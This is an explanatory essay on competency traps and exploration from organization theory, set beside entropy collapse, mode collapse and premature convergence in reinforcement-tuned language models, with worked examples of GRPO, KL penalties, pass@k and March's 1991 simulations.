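# Competency traps and exploration collapse in reinforcement-tuned language models

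## What a competency trap is and how language models are trained by reward

A competency trap occurs when an organization keeps using an inferior method because it has become good at it through practice, and never practices a better method enough to benefit from it. The idea comes from organization theory, chiefly James March and colleagues' work on how organizations learn from experience. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, show something that looks similar. Developers usually finish training them with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded answers more likely. Models trained this way often lose variety, stop improving early, or repeat one kind of answer. Whether a theory about organizations explains this uniformity depends on what the theory claims, what the training does step by step, and which kind of uniformity is at issue.

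### The trap and its loop

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe an organization as a set of routines, meaning the rules, procedures, strategies and technologies it uses to do its work. The organization learns which routines to use by repeating those that met its targets and dropping those that did not. At the same time, it gets better at whichever routine it is using. A routine's results therefore depend on both its merits and how much the organization has practiced it, and the organization cannot tell from the results alone how much each contributed.

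Using a procedure builds skill at it, skill brings success, and success leads to more use. This loop is often harmless. If the favored procedure has the highest potential, the result is ordinary specialization, which Levitt and March count as an advantage. A competency trap occurs when the favored procedure is inferior and its repeated use has the effect of "keeping experience with a superior procedure inadequate to make it rewarding to use."

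Their everyday example is software. An organization learns to use some systems rather than others while also becoming more skilled with the ones it uses. Suppose an office handles 70 orders a day with the package its staff know. With a new package, it would handle 50 a day in the first weeks and 90 after a year. Every short trial would correctly show that the old package is better for now, but none would last long enough to show what the office loses by keeping it.

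Levitt and March also give two familiar examples on the scale of a whole society, the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine in cars. These illustrate the mechanism but do not prove it, because Levitt and March do not measure what society would have gained from a rival keyboard or engine. They add that an old routine is unlikely to last if the new one is far better. The risk of a trap is higher when an organization chooses quickly among routines, because it has little time to become good at a new one, and lower when it gains skill in a new routine quickly.

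The best-known terms for this come from March (1991), *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. Exploration means trying alternatives whose value is unknown, through search, experiment, risk taking or play. Exploitation means using and refining what already works. An organization needs both, and they compete for the same money and time. Too much exploration leaves it with many undeveloped ideas and no real competence. But organizations are mostly pushed toward exploitation, because its benefits are sooner, more certain and closer to the people who did the work. Basic research takes longer than product development and its results are less certain, so an organization that learns from feedback tends to favor product development. March concluded that this makes adaptive processes potentially self-destructive. The 1991 paper simulates an organization whose members come to share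 beliefs, and rivals competing for first place. Simulations of one learner choosing between methods come from other work.

Writers on AI have already borrowed the term. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) credits March with the warning and applies it to the stored skills of AI agents, which are written procedures that an agent looks up when it gets a task. This use is nearly literal because a company's written procedures are routines in Levitt and March's sense, whether a person or a program follows them. Applying the term to a model's weights departs further from its original meaning.

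### One arithmetic problem, eight answers

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To sample an answer, a computer draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that only the draw is random, since appending a token is deterministic. Given a fixed prompt, then, variety in a model's answers comes only from its own probabilities, whereas a firm gets variety from new staff, odd customers and accidents.

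A language model might be given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and sample eight answers, each with its working. Two reach the correct answer, 408, one by splitting the problem into 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 and the other by splitting it into 24 × 10 + 24 × 7. The other six are wrong. A program compares each final number with 408 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward gives the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an answer did than the model's usual attempt. The advantage is +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the correct answers more likely and the tokens in the wrong answers less likely. A cap known as clipping limits the incentive to change these probabilities a lot in one update. The program then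 samples new answers from the updated model and repeats the process.

A third method, 17 × 25 − 17, would have worked just as well, but none of the eight answers happened to use it. It therefore received no reward in this round, while two other methods became more likely to appear in the next. This resembles the loop that Levitt and March describe. However, making a method more frequent is not quite the same as becoming more skilled at it, and much of the comparison depends on that difference.

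The procedure is, in outline, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The earlier standard algorithm, PPO, needed a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer should be expected to do. GRPO uses the average of the group in its place. It also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

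In the example, the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. A single correct answer among eight would score +2.65, while each of four correct answers among eight would score +1. Some later versions skip this step. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists one of them, Dr. GRPO, which does so to reduce bias. The number of answers per question also varies. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, used 16.

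### Where the reward comes from, and what holds the model back

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a poem or giving advice. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described an early version in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They showed people four continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best. They then trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict those picks, and trained the language model to produce text that the reward model scored highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number is correct or whether a program passes its tests. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes the difference as one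 between a learned judge and a program.

The choice of algorithm is separate from the choice of where the reward comes from. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that RLHF and RLVR differ mainly in what the reward means and much less in how the algorithm works. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO with a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* used automatic checks for mathematics and code, and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

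Many of these recipes also keep a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted this from the reward:

β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

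If the policy has made an answer ten times more likely than it was under the reference model, and β is 0.1, the penalty lowers the answer's reward by about 0.23. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It rewards the policy for staying varied, it keeps the policy among texts that the reward model can score accurately, and in their tasks it kept the writing coherent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, justifies the penalty on the grounds that without it the policy can over-optimize an imperfect reward model.

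How well does the penalty protect variety? *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a short proof that it does. The penalty is equivalent to a bonus for spread plus a pull toward whatever the reference model favors, and at the best trade-off each option's probability is proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. No option that the reference model allows ever falls to zero, and the paper concludes that the policy cannot collapse. But "above zero" can be a very small number. With τ at 0.1, an option whose reward is higher by 1 gains a factor of about 22,000 over its rival. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to the practical position: the pressure toward a single outcome comes from maximizing average reward, and the KL penalty merely opposes it and needs careful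 tuning.

Current RLVR work often uses only a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient at 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *AgentMath* (2025) omit the penalty altogether, which *AgentMath* says helps exploration. Removing the penalty also removes a bonus for spread, but it can still help exploration because the pull toward the reference model holds down good answers that the reference model rated unlikely.

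### Measuring spread and measuring success

Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For options with probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log p, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Three equally likely options have an entropy of 1.58 bits. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.92 bits, 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.16 bits, and certainty gives 0. For a language model, researchers compute entropy over all possible next tokens at each position in an answer and usually report the average. Entropy collapse is a fast fall in entropy during training.

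Success needs its own measure, because a model may fail on its first attempt and succeed on its fifth. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that gets 17 × 24 right a quarter of the time has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@8 of 0.90. These values come from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single answer is correct. In practice p is unknown, and in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) warn that putting an estimate of p into this formula biases the result. They instead draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random k of the n include at least one correct answer: 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct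 answers out of eight and k = 4, their method gives 0.79, while putting the estimate p = 2/8 into the first formula gives 0.68.

The choice of k can change which model looks better. Suppose one model has an even chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, while another always solves five and never solves the other five. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at k = 100 the first model's pass@k is almost 1 and the second's is still 0.5. Researchers call the share of problems a model can solve in many attempts its coverage, and they measure it by pass@k at large k.

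### Three things that are not the same

Falling entropy, mode collapse and premature convergence need different evidence, but papers on this subject often treat them as one event. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026), in discussing entropy collapse, describes RL driving a model toward "a suboptimal solution with reduced behavioral diversity." *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) includes low entropy in its definition of mode collapse. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the answers, not on how good they are. Mode collapse is a concentration of probability on one or a few kinds of answer when several are good, so diagnosing it requires knowing which answers are good. Premature convergence means that training has stopped improving the policy even though it could have reached a better one. Showing this requires producing the better policy, or at least giving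 a strong reason to think it was reachable.

In the earlier 17 × 24 example, suppose the model only ever answers 408, 398 or 418. Training changes the probabilities of these answers from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Entropy falls by about 90 percent, from 1.57 bits to 0.16, because the model has learned to give the right answer more reliably. This is not mode collapse, since only 408 was ever right and no good alternative has been lost. It is not premature convergence either, since the success rate has risen from 40 to 98 percent, nearly the most that any policy could achieve.

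If the prompt instead asks for a bakery's name, and customers like the three possible names equally well, the same shift in probability is mode collapse. It is still not premature convergence as the training measures it, because if all three names earn the same reward, no other policy would earn more. Identifying mode collapse therefore requires a standard for how varied the answers should be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's diversity with that of a target distribution. A ratio of 1 means the diversity is right, a ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the model's answers are too varied. By that standard, a model that gives one answer nine times in ten has the right diversity if the people it imitates do the same.

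A policy can also get stuck while its entropy stays high. Suppose one method solves 60 percent of some class of problems and another would solve 90 percent. If the policy always uses the weaker method but words it in a thousand equally likely ways, its entropy over answers is about 10 bits. Yang and colleagues warn that a model can produce many variations that all follow one strategy. *Long-MDR* (2026), which deals with research agents that take more than 75 turns with search tools, warns that one confident early choice can fix the rest of the search, so a modest fall in token entropy can hide a large loss of exploration. It diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling and reward has also stopped rising, because "policy convergence and entropy collapse are not the same event." This rule is sensible for an alarm, but it cannot show whether a policy stopped improving because it was stuck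 or because nothing better was available.

In these terms, a competency trap is premature convergence with a particular cause. A better method must have been available to the learner, and success with a worse method must have kept the learner from practising the better one enough to benefit from it. A fall in entropy doesn't establish either condition, and neither does a chatbot's habit of always suggesting the same name for a bakery.

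## Simulations of one learner choosing between an old and a new method

A few lines of arithmetic can show a simple competency trap. Suppose a method's payoff is its potential multiplied by the learner's skill at it, and each use closes a tenth of the gap between present skill and full skill. The old method has a potential of 10 and the learner's skill at it is 0.7, so its payoff is 7. The new method has a potential of 15, but the learner's skill at it is 0.3, so its payoff is only 4.5.

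After n uses, skill at the new method is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9^n. If the learner switches now, the first three uses yield 4.5, 5.55 and about 6.5, each less than the old method's 7. The fourth yields 7.35, and by the seventh the gains have made up for the early losses. More practice with the old method increases the losses from switching, even though the new method is unchanged. If the learner waits until its skill at the old method is practically perfect and each use yields 10, the first eight uses of the new method yield less than 10, and the learner needs eighteen uses to recover its losses.

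A learner that always picks the method with the higher current payoff will never switch, at either 7 or 10. Whether it should switch depends on how many uses it has left. A learner at 7 does better to stay if it has five uses left, but with fifty left it would earn about 175 fewer points by staying than by switching.

Unlike this sum, March and his colleagues' models include how a learner decides that a result was good enough and what it does next.

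### Targets, search and practice

Levinthal and March (1981), in *A model of adaptive organizational search*, simulated an organization that looks for better technology and judges its own results as it goes. Whitford, in *Path Dependence and Adaptive Processes among Public Agencies*, restates the equations and reruns them with government agencies in mind. In each period,

performance = (1 + a) × technology − spending on refinement − spending on innovation

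Here "technology" is a number for how well the organization's current method works, and a is a random shock from outside. Refinement is a search for small changes to the current method, and innovation is a search for methods that differ more from it. The organization adopts whichever looks best among its current method and the ones it finds, though it can misjudge a method it has not yet used. The more an organization has done of either kind of search, the more candidates it finds with that kind for the same money, with diminishing returns.

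The organization measures its performance against a target that follows its own past:

new target = b × latest performance + (1 − b) × old target

The organization registers only whether it met its target, not by how much. If it searched, meeting the target makes it more inclined to search again, and falling short makes it less inclined. If it did not search, the effect reverses, so meeting the target makes it less inclined to start searching.

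A learner can easily meet such a target by getting better at what it already does. In the example, the old method's payoff rises from 7 towards 10, so each payoff is higher than any average of the earlier ones. The learner counts every result as a success and never looks at anything else.

Whitford started two identical agencies in a steady state, forced each to make three searches in the first period, and followed them for 100 periods. Both improved, but they soon almost stopped searching and kept the technology they had. They settled at different levels of performance despite following the same rules. The lower agency had converged prematurely, since its twin reached a higher level through better luck. When Whitford halved the weight that the agencies gave to their latest experience in deciding whether to search, the lasting gap disappeared. Outside pressure, simulated by crediting whichever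 agency did worse with only half its performance, helped less. It set off new bursts of innovation, but the two agencies still settled at different levels.

In Whitford's version of the 1981 model, practice makes the organization better at searching but does not improve the technology itself. A 1985 model by Herriott, Levinthal and March is closer to the worked example, since the organization learns which strategy to follow while also learning how to operate within each one. Levitt and March's point that learning quickly which method to use raises the risk of a trap, while learning quickly how to use a new method lowers it, comes from this model.

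To see why, suppose the learner in the worked example puts off its decision and alternates between the two methods, so that it gets equal practice at both.

| Pair of uses | Old method pays | New method pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 7.30 | 5.55 |
| 3 | 7.57 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7.81 | 7.35 |
| 5 | 8.03 | 8.11 |

A learner that decides after the first pair chooses the old method permanently, while one that waits until the fifth chooses the new method. Learning the new method faster would also help. If each use closed half the gap in skill, the second use of the new method would yield a payoff of 9.75, and even a hasty learner would notice this as long as it tried the method twice. Learning the old method faster doesn't help, because it raises the payoff that the new method has to beat.

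Levinthal and March (1993) add in *The Myopia of Learning* that learning at one level reduces the pressure to learn at another. For example, an arms manufacturer facing cuts in the US military budget can look for foreign buyers. This is sensible, but it also lets the firm put off asking whether it should make something else.

### The hot stove effect

Payoffs in the worked example follow a fixed curve, but real results vary. Bad luck can lead a learner to avoid a good method, even when practice doesn't affect how well the method works. Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect in 2001. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) explains that the effect occurs because a learner that overestimates a method keeps using it and discovers the mistake, while one that underestimates it avoids it and never sees the results that would correct its belief.

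Denrell proves that learners underestimate a method on average even if bad results only make them use it less, whereas earlier theoretical work on the effect assumed that bad results may lead them to avoid it altogether. Learners often keep using a method they like less. For example, a firm that prefers graduates of university A will still hire a few from university B when too few of A's graduates accept its offers. In the simplest case Denrell analyzes, payoffs come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. Across such learners, the final average has a mean of −0.141 and is negative for 58.7 percent of them.

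Ten further draws dilute a first average of +1 to about 1/6, but a first average of −1 gets only one further draw and rises only to about −2/3. The bias grows with noisier payoffs, reaching −0.705 at a standard deviation of 5. It shrinks as the learner keeps sampling, so it matters most for learners with little experience.

Most learners can end up too pessimistic even when they account for how small their sample is. Denrell shows this with Bayesian learners, who start from the correct distribution of possible values and give a small sample appropriately little weight. In one of his simulations, 57.7 percent of them believed the value was below zero, although they all knew that only half of the values were. Their beliefs were still right on average, because the pessimists had seen little and held mild opinions, while the smaller group of optimists had seen more and held stronger ones.

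A competency trap and a hot stove effect can look the same from outside, because in both the learner neglects a better method. In a hot stove effect, the learner underestimates the method's present value, and a few more trials would tend to correct the error. In a competency trap, the learner is right that one more trial of the new method would yield only 5.55, and that return discourages further trials. Anyone who claims that a language model has fallen into either one therefore has to establish whether training led the model to undervalue the neglected method or left it unpractised in that method.

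### Learners that look ahead

Valuing the future or exploring more does not make a learner safe from competency traps, though much of the literature attributes them to short-sightedness. Denrell and Le Mens (2020) show this in *Revisiting the competency trap* by comparing alternatives that start well and get worse with practice against alternatives that start badly and improve, with the same expected value for both. Even a rational learner with foresight, following the optimal strategy for balancing exploration and exploitation, comes to prefer the ones that start well. The cause is again the asymmetry in error correction. Denrell and Le Mens conclude that even a well-designed selection system will be biased against late bloomers.

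If the best possible learner also neglects slow starters, a learner's neglect of them does not show that it learned badly. The bias alone does not show a loss either, because the alternatives in this comparison were equally valuable to begin with. Showing that learning failed would also require comparing what the learner earned with what a feasible strategy would have earned with the same information.

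*Cautious Exploitation*, a simulation study in the journal *Organization Science*, compares strategies for choosing among options, and its results cast some doubt on the usual advice to explore more. The learner chooses among 100 options over 100 periods. Each option pays 1 or 0 with its own fixed probability, and the learner starts with a belief of 0.5 about each. After each result, it moves its belief about that option a fraction φ of the way towards the payoff. A second setting, τ, controls how readily it picks options it rates lower. At τ = 0, it always picks the option it rates highest.

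Across 10,000 sets of options, the best learner was slow to change its beliefs (φ = 0.1) and never explored deliberately (τ = 0). It earned about 21 percent less than it would have by choosing the best option every time. An equally slow learner with the highest exploration setting, τ = 0.1, did worst, earning about 44 percent less than the maximum. Learners that changed their beliefs very quickly earned about 32 percent less than the maximum, whatever their exploration setting.

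The winning learner searched poorly. It tried only seven or eight of the 100 options, the best of which was typically around the 90th percentile, and it was more likely than most learners to get stuck on an option outside the top tenth. But it was good at keeping a good option once it had one. If it was using a top-tenth option in period 99, it almost always used the same one in period 100, while the slow learner that explored did so about 5 percent of the time. If its belief in an option has reached 0.8 and its next-best belief is the 0.5 it holds about untried options, it will leave after five failures in a row, whereas with φ = 1 it would leave after one.

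These results depend on the noise. When the first try of each option reveals its exact value, a learner that never explores stops at the first option better than 0.5, and moderate exploration with quick changes of belief does best. The results also depend on how beliefs change. Several earlier studies that favored moderate exploration set each belief to the average of past results. Under that rule, each new result counts for less than the one before, so the learner's beliefs become hard to change, and deliberate exploration compensates for this. With ten options, the best learner using that rule lost about 12 percent, while the slow learner that always took its favorite lost about 11 percent.

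Slowness has a different effect in *Cautious Exploitation* than in the 1985 finding that fast learning among methods is dangerous. In the alternating example, deciding slowly keeps both methods in use until practice can show which is better, whereas in *Cautious Exploitation* changing beliefs slowly keeps one option in use. A learner that began with accurate beliefs about today's payoffs, 7 and 4.5, and always took its favorite would never try the new method, however slowly its beliefs changed. Because no option in the *Cautious Exploitation* simulation improves with use, the simulation can't show how valuable exploration is when practice matters. But the learner that did best overall was also unusually prone to lock-in, which is a good reason not to treat every instance of lock-in as a loss.

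### Early success and repeated failure

Rhee and Kim (2015), in *Great Vessels Take a Long Time to Mature*, simulated organizations that build up separate competences in exploitation and exploration. They propose that an early first success can harm performance and survival more than a late one, because competence in exploration takes a long time to develop. This recalls the 1981 model, in which organizations get better at searching with practice. A firm that succeeds early may stop searching before it has learned how to do it. In Rhee and Kim's simulations, the harm also depends on how the organization's targets respond to its own history and to the performance of others.

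Targets also determine which way a learner goes wrong. In their 1993 article, Levinthal and March call it a success trap when exploitation drives out exploration, a process driven by the competency trap. In the opposite case, a failure trap, an organization tries something new, fails, drops it for something else and fails again. They give three reasons for this cycle: most new ideas are bad, even good ones tend to perform poorly until the organization has some experience with them, and organizations lower their targets more slowly than they raise them, so disappointment lasts.

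Both traps can come from the same skill curve. With a target of 7, the learner in the worked example succeeds with the old method from the start and never tries the new one. With a target of 12, the old method fails even when the learner has perfected it, and the new method passes 12 only on the thirteenth use. A learner that tries each new method only three or four times will drop it, start again with another at low skill, and drop that one too. It would never become good at any method, though it would score high on most measures of variety.

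Levinthal and March think the success trap is the more common problem. A rapid rise in targets or false feedback that exaggerates the value of exploring can break it. Breaking the failure trap takes an exceptionally good alternative or a rapid fall in targets. Raising the target is therefore risky, because it pushes the learner off the old method but, if it stays high, can also push the learner off the new one before practice has made it rewarding.

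## March's 1991 simulations of shared beliefs and of competition

The first of March's two 1991 models has fifty people with opinions, a set of official opinions, and rules for copying opinions between the two. It tracks how much of what the people know at the start ends up in the official set. Unlike a learner who tries an old and a new method to find out how well each one works, the people in this model have no methods to choose between and receive no payoffs.

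### Fifty members and a code

Reality in the model is a list of 30 facts, each with a random value of 1 or −1. Each of the 50 members holds a belief of 1, −1 or 0 about every fact, where 0 means no opinion. All three are equally likely at the start, so members begin with an average of ten right beliefs, ten wrong ones and ten 0s. The organizational code stands for the beliefs built into an organization's procedures, norms and rules, and it begins with 0 on every fact.

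In each period, members learn from the code. Where the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, the member switches to it with probability p1, the rate of socialization. In the same period, the code learns from the members who are right about more of the 30 facts than it is. If most of this superior group disagree with the code about a fact, the code keeps its old belief with probability

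(1 − p2)^k

where p2 is the code's learning rate and k is the number of superior members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If five disagree and one agrees, k is 4. A code with p2 = 0.5 then changes its belief 94 percent of the time, and a code with p2 = 0.1 changes it 34 percent of the time. Knowledge is the share of the 30 facts that the code or a member has right. March ran each setting 80 times and averaged the results.

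Nobody in the model checks beliefs against reality. Reality only determines who belongs to the superior group, but this is enough for the code to improve. Chanda and McKelvey (2018), in *A Computational Study Explaining Processes Underlying Phase Transition*, ran the model 10,000 times per setting and tracked the code's first steps with p2 at 0.5. After one update, the code was right about 40 percent of the facts and wrong about another 40 percent. The code had started with no knowledge, so nearly every member outscored it and so was in the superior group, and the majority view among fifty random opinions is right only half the time.

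The next update was much better. A code with 12 facts right can learn only from members with at least 13 right, and about eight of the fifty members start with that many. These eight average 14 right beliefs and 8 wrong ones, so their majority is usually right. After the second update, the code was right about 60 percent of the facts and wrong about 32 percent.

Every switch removes a difference between a member and the code, so beliefs converge. Once everyone agrees with the code, no member outscores it and no belief can change again, including any false ones that remain.

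### Why slow members leave the code better informed

In March's simulations, final knowledge was highest by far when members learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from members. Copying the code helps a member at first, because the code is closer to reality than the average member. But the code can learn only from members who disagree with it. If members give up their unusual beliefs quickly, the correct ones disappear along with the wrong ones before the code can adopt them.

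At the start, the chance that none of the fifty members is right about a given fact is (2/3)^50, or about one in 640 million. An organization that ends up right about 70 percent of the facts has therefore lost knowledge that some of its members once had about the other 30 percent.

March found that when members learn fast, the code ends up with more correct entries if it learns slowly. A likely reason is that the first vote is close to random. At p2 = 0.9, this vote fills about nine tenths of the code's entries, and fast-learning members adopt the errors at once. At p2 = 0.1, it fills only about a third. Members cannot copy a blank entry, so they keep more of their own beliefs until a better-informed group votes.

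March also tried mixing fast learners (p1 = 0.9) with slow ones (p1 = 0.1). For any given average rate, the mixture ended with more knowledge than a population in which everyone learned at that average. Chanda and McKelvey's runs, with p2 at 0.5, give the size of the difference:

| Average p1 | Final knowledge, everyone at the average | Final knowledge, fast and slow mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.817 |
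| 0.4 | 0.748 | 0.797 |
| 0.6 | 0.717 | 0.772 |
| 0.8 | 0.698 | 0.727 |

Slow learners contribute most of the new knowledge, but until beliefs converge, fast learners benefit more from it because they copy the improved code sooner. A member who wants to be right soon has no reason to learn slowly while others learn fast. If members choose their own learning rates, the organization may end up with too few slow learners.

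### Agreement without experience

March describes the competency trap in his introduction to these models, but his simulation of shared beliefs doesn't demonstrate it. March writes, "Neither the individuals nor the organizations experience reality." No member acts on a belief, earns anything from it or gets better at anything by repetition. The model cannot produce a hot stove effect either, because no member has a bad experience to learn from.

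The members in March's model agree too early. The organization stops improving at a level below one it could have reached, since the same members with the same starting beliefs would on average have done better had they copied the code more slowly. This fits the definition of premature convergence, but the cause is the loss of variety through copying, which differs from the cause of a competency trap, and the remedy differs too. More practice with a neglected method would help a learner in a competency trap, whereas March's members have nothing to practice and need someone who still disagrees.

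March uses "exploration" here to mean the variety that remains in members' beliefs while they are slow to conform. The members don't search or experiment.

### One member who is right

Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduced the model to a single fact, which makes it possible to calculate the chance that a true belief survives. Suppose the code and all the members but one are wrong. The members' learning rate is p and the code's is q. Each period has one of three outcomes:

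- With probability q, the code adopts the truth. Everyone else eventually copies it from the code, even if the one member who was right gave up the belief in that same period.
- With probability p(1 − q), the code fails to learn and the member switches to the code's false belief. The truth is then lost for good.
- With probability (1 − p)(1 − q), neither changes, and the next period starts from the same position.

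The third outcome only delays the result. The chance that the truth spreads is therefore the chance of the first outcome divided by the combined chance of the first two:

q / (q + p(1 − q)) = q / (p + q − pq)

The truth spreads only if it is adopted before it dies out. With q at 0.5, this happens with probability 0.91 if p is 0.1, but only 0.53 if p is 0.9. The size of the organization makes no difference, because everyone else is already wrong.

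Jo points out that fast learning by members raises the chance that the correct belief disappears when the code is wrong, but when the code is right, it only speeds up the spread of a belief that would reach everyone anyway. Over the long run, fast learning can therefore only do harm in this version of the model.

The same reasoning explains the advantage of mixed learning rates. Suppose two members hold the truth and q is again 0.5. If both learn at a rate of 0.5, Jo's solution gives the truth a 0.76 chance of spreading. If one learns at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the chance rises to 0.91, although the average rate is still 0.5. The slow member alone would give the truth nearly the same chance.

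Jo's formula always favors a faster code, whereas March found that a slower one does better when members learn fast. The formula also covers only one fact, so anyone who knows more than the code must be right about that fact, and the code never learns anything false. It therefore describes how an organization loses a true belief, but not how it acquires a false one. In March's model, a member can be right about 20 facts and pass on a false belief about another, although the code follows the majority of the superior group, which would usually outvote a single member.

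### When slow learning makes things worse

March's members start out right as often as they are wrong. Chanda, Ray and McKelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, changed this by replacing 15 percent of each member's starting beliefs with false ones. That left members right about 28 percent of the facts and wrong about 43 percent. After its first update, the code was wrong about 84 percent of the facts and right about 7 percent. Because the code scored so low, badly informed members also qualified for the superior group, and the code learned from them from then on.

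Fast learning now gave the better result. A mixed population with an average learning rate of 0.8 ended up with correct beliefs about 35 percent of the facts, compared with 17 percent for an average rate of 0.2, and both did worse than guessing would have. Members lose knowledge while they are in contact with a bad code, and that contact lasts longer in a slow organization. By the time the fast learners had caught up with the slow ones, the slow learners' knowledge had fallen to about 23 percent in the faster organization and 14 percent in the slower one.

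The advantage switched from slow to fast learning when about 10 percent of beliefs had been replaced. March's result in favor of slow learning therefore depends on members not being too badly misinformed initially. Chanda and colleagues also noticed that March recommends a balance between exploration and exploitation, but in this part of his simulation, where membership is stable and reality doesn't change, the mixture with the most slow learners always does best.

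### Newcomers and a changing world

March's model supports balancing exploration and exploitation when it includes turnover. In each period, every member has a probability p3 of being replaced by a recruit with random beliefs. Turnover lowers the code's knowledge after 20 periods if members learn slowly, because the organization uses too little of what it knows, but a moderate amount raises the code's knowledge if members learn fast, with p1 at 0.9.

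Recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but they are occasionally right where the code is wrong, while long-serving members mostly know what the code already contains. An organization that hires people who already share its official beliefs therefore loses much of the benefit of turnover.

Turnover matters even more when reality changes. March gave each fact a 2 percent chance of reversing in every period, with both learning rates at 0.5. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose at first and then fell to the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Everyone had come to agree with the code, so it could no longer learn from anyone as the facts kept changing. Once a code stops changing, its accuracy decays toward chance. If it starts out correct on 80 percent of the facts, it will on average be correct on 65 percent after 17 periods and 54 percent after 50.

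March reports that the code's knowledge falls to 0, but he defines that knowledge as the share of facts the code has right, and guessing would score one half on that measure. Guessing would score 0 only if wrong beliefs counted against right ones. On either scale, the organization loses all the knowledge it gained by learning.

With p3 at 0.1, about five new members arrived in each period, and the code kept a moderate level of knowledge throughout. Jo's simplified version gives some idea of the best rate of turnover. With one member and both learning rates at 0.5, the best replacement rate is about 19 percent per period when the fact has a 2 percent chance of reversing, and about 31 percent when that chance is 10 percent. Even at the best rate, knowledge tends to be lower in a less stable world.

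Turnover creates a conflict of interest similar to the one over slow learning. In a changing world, each member benefits when the organization keeps bringing in new people, as long as someone else leaves to make room. March expected members to seek secure positions for themselves and limit other members' access to them.

### Rebuilding the model from its description

To test whether March's published description was enough to reproduce his results, Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, wrote a new program from it alone. The new program's graphs did not match his. March then gave them his original program. According to Chanda (2021), in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*, the original program contained three features that March's article either left out or contradicted. Removing them strengthened March's theoretical findings. Chanda, Ray and McKelvey also dropped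 the undocumented steps and found only minor differences from the published values.

March's published rule for k can be programmed in more than one way. Suppose the code is neutral on a fact, while 20 superior members believe 1, 15 believe −1 and 15 are also neutral. Read literally, the rule gives a k of 20, because 35 members differ from the code and 15 do not. Chanda and McKelvey instead subtract the number who believe −1 from the number who believe 1, which gives a k of 5. With p2 at 0.1, the chance that the code remains neutral is 12 percent on the literal reading and 59 percent on theirs.

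In an earlier replication, *Preliminary Analysis of Distributional Equivalence in a Model Docking Study*, Tivnan (2006) also could not consistently reproduce March's patterns using only March's article, and succeeded only with another researcher's notes. A software engineer then ran March's original program so that Tivnan could compare the two versions. Tivnan compared them at 27 combinations of p1 and p2, with 80 runs of each, and did this three times with different batches of runs. Only one of the 81 tests showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about four.

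March's program produces the patterns he reported, and the main ones also appear in a version that follows the text of his 1991 paper. The exact heights of the paper's curves are less reliable.

### Competition for first place

In March's second model, which has no beliefs or code, an organization's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution. It succeeds only if it beats all N rivals, whose performances each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An organization with the same distribution as its rivals would come first with probability 1/(N + 1). March asked how a different mean or variance would change that probability.

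An organization that scores y beats one rival with probability Φ(y), the share of the standard normal distribution below y. It beats all N rivals with probability Φ(y)^N, so in a large field it needs an exceptional score to have a good chance of finishing first. With a score of 1, it beats one rival 84 percent of the time but beats all of a hundred rivals only about three times in 100 million. With a score of 3, it beats all hundred 87 percent of the time.

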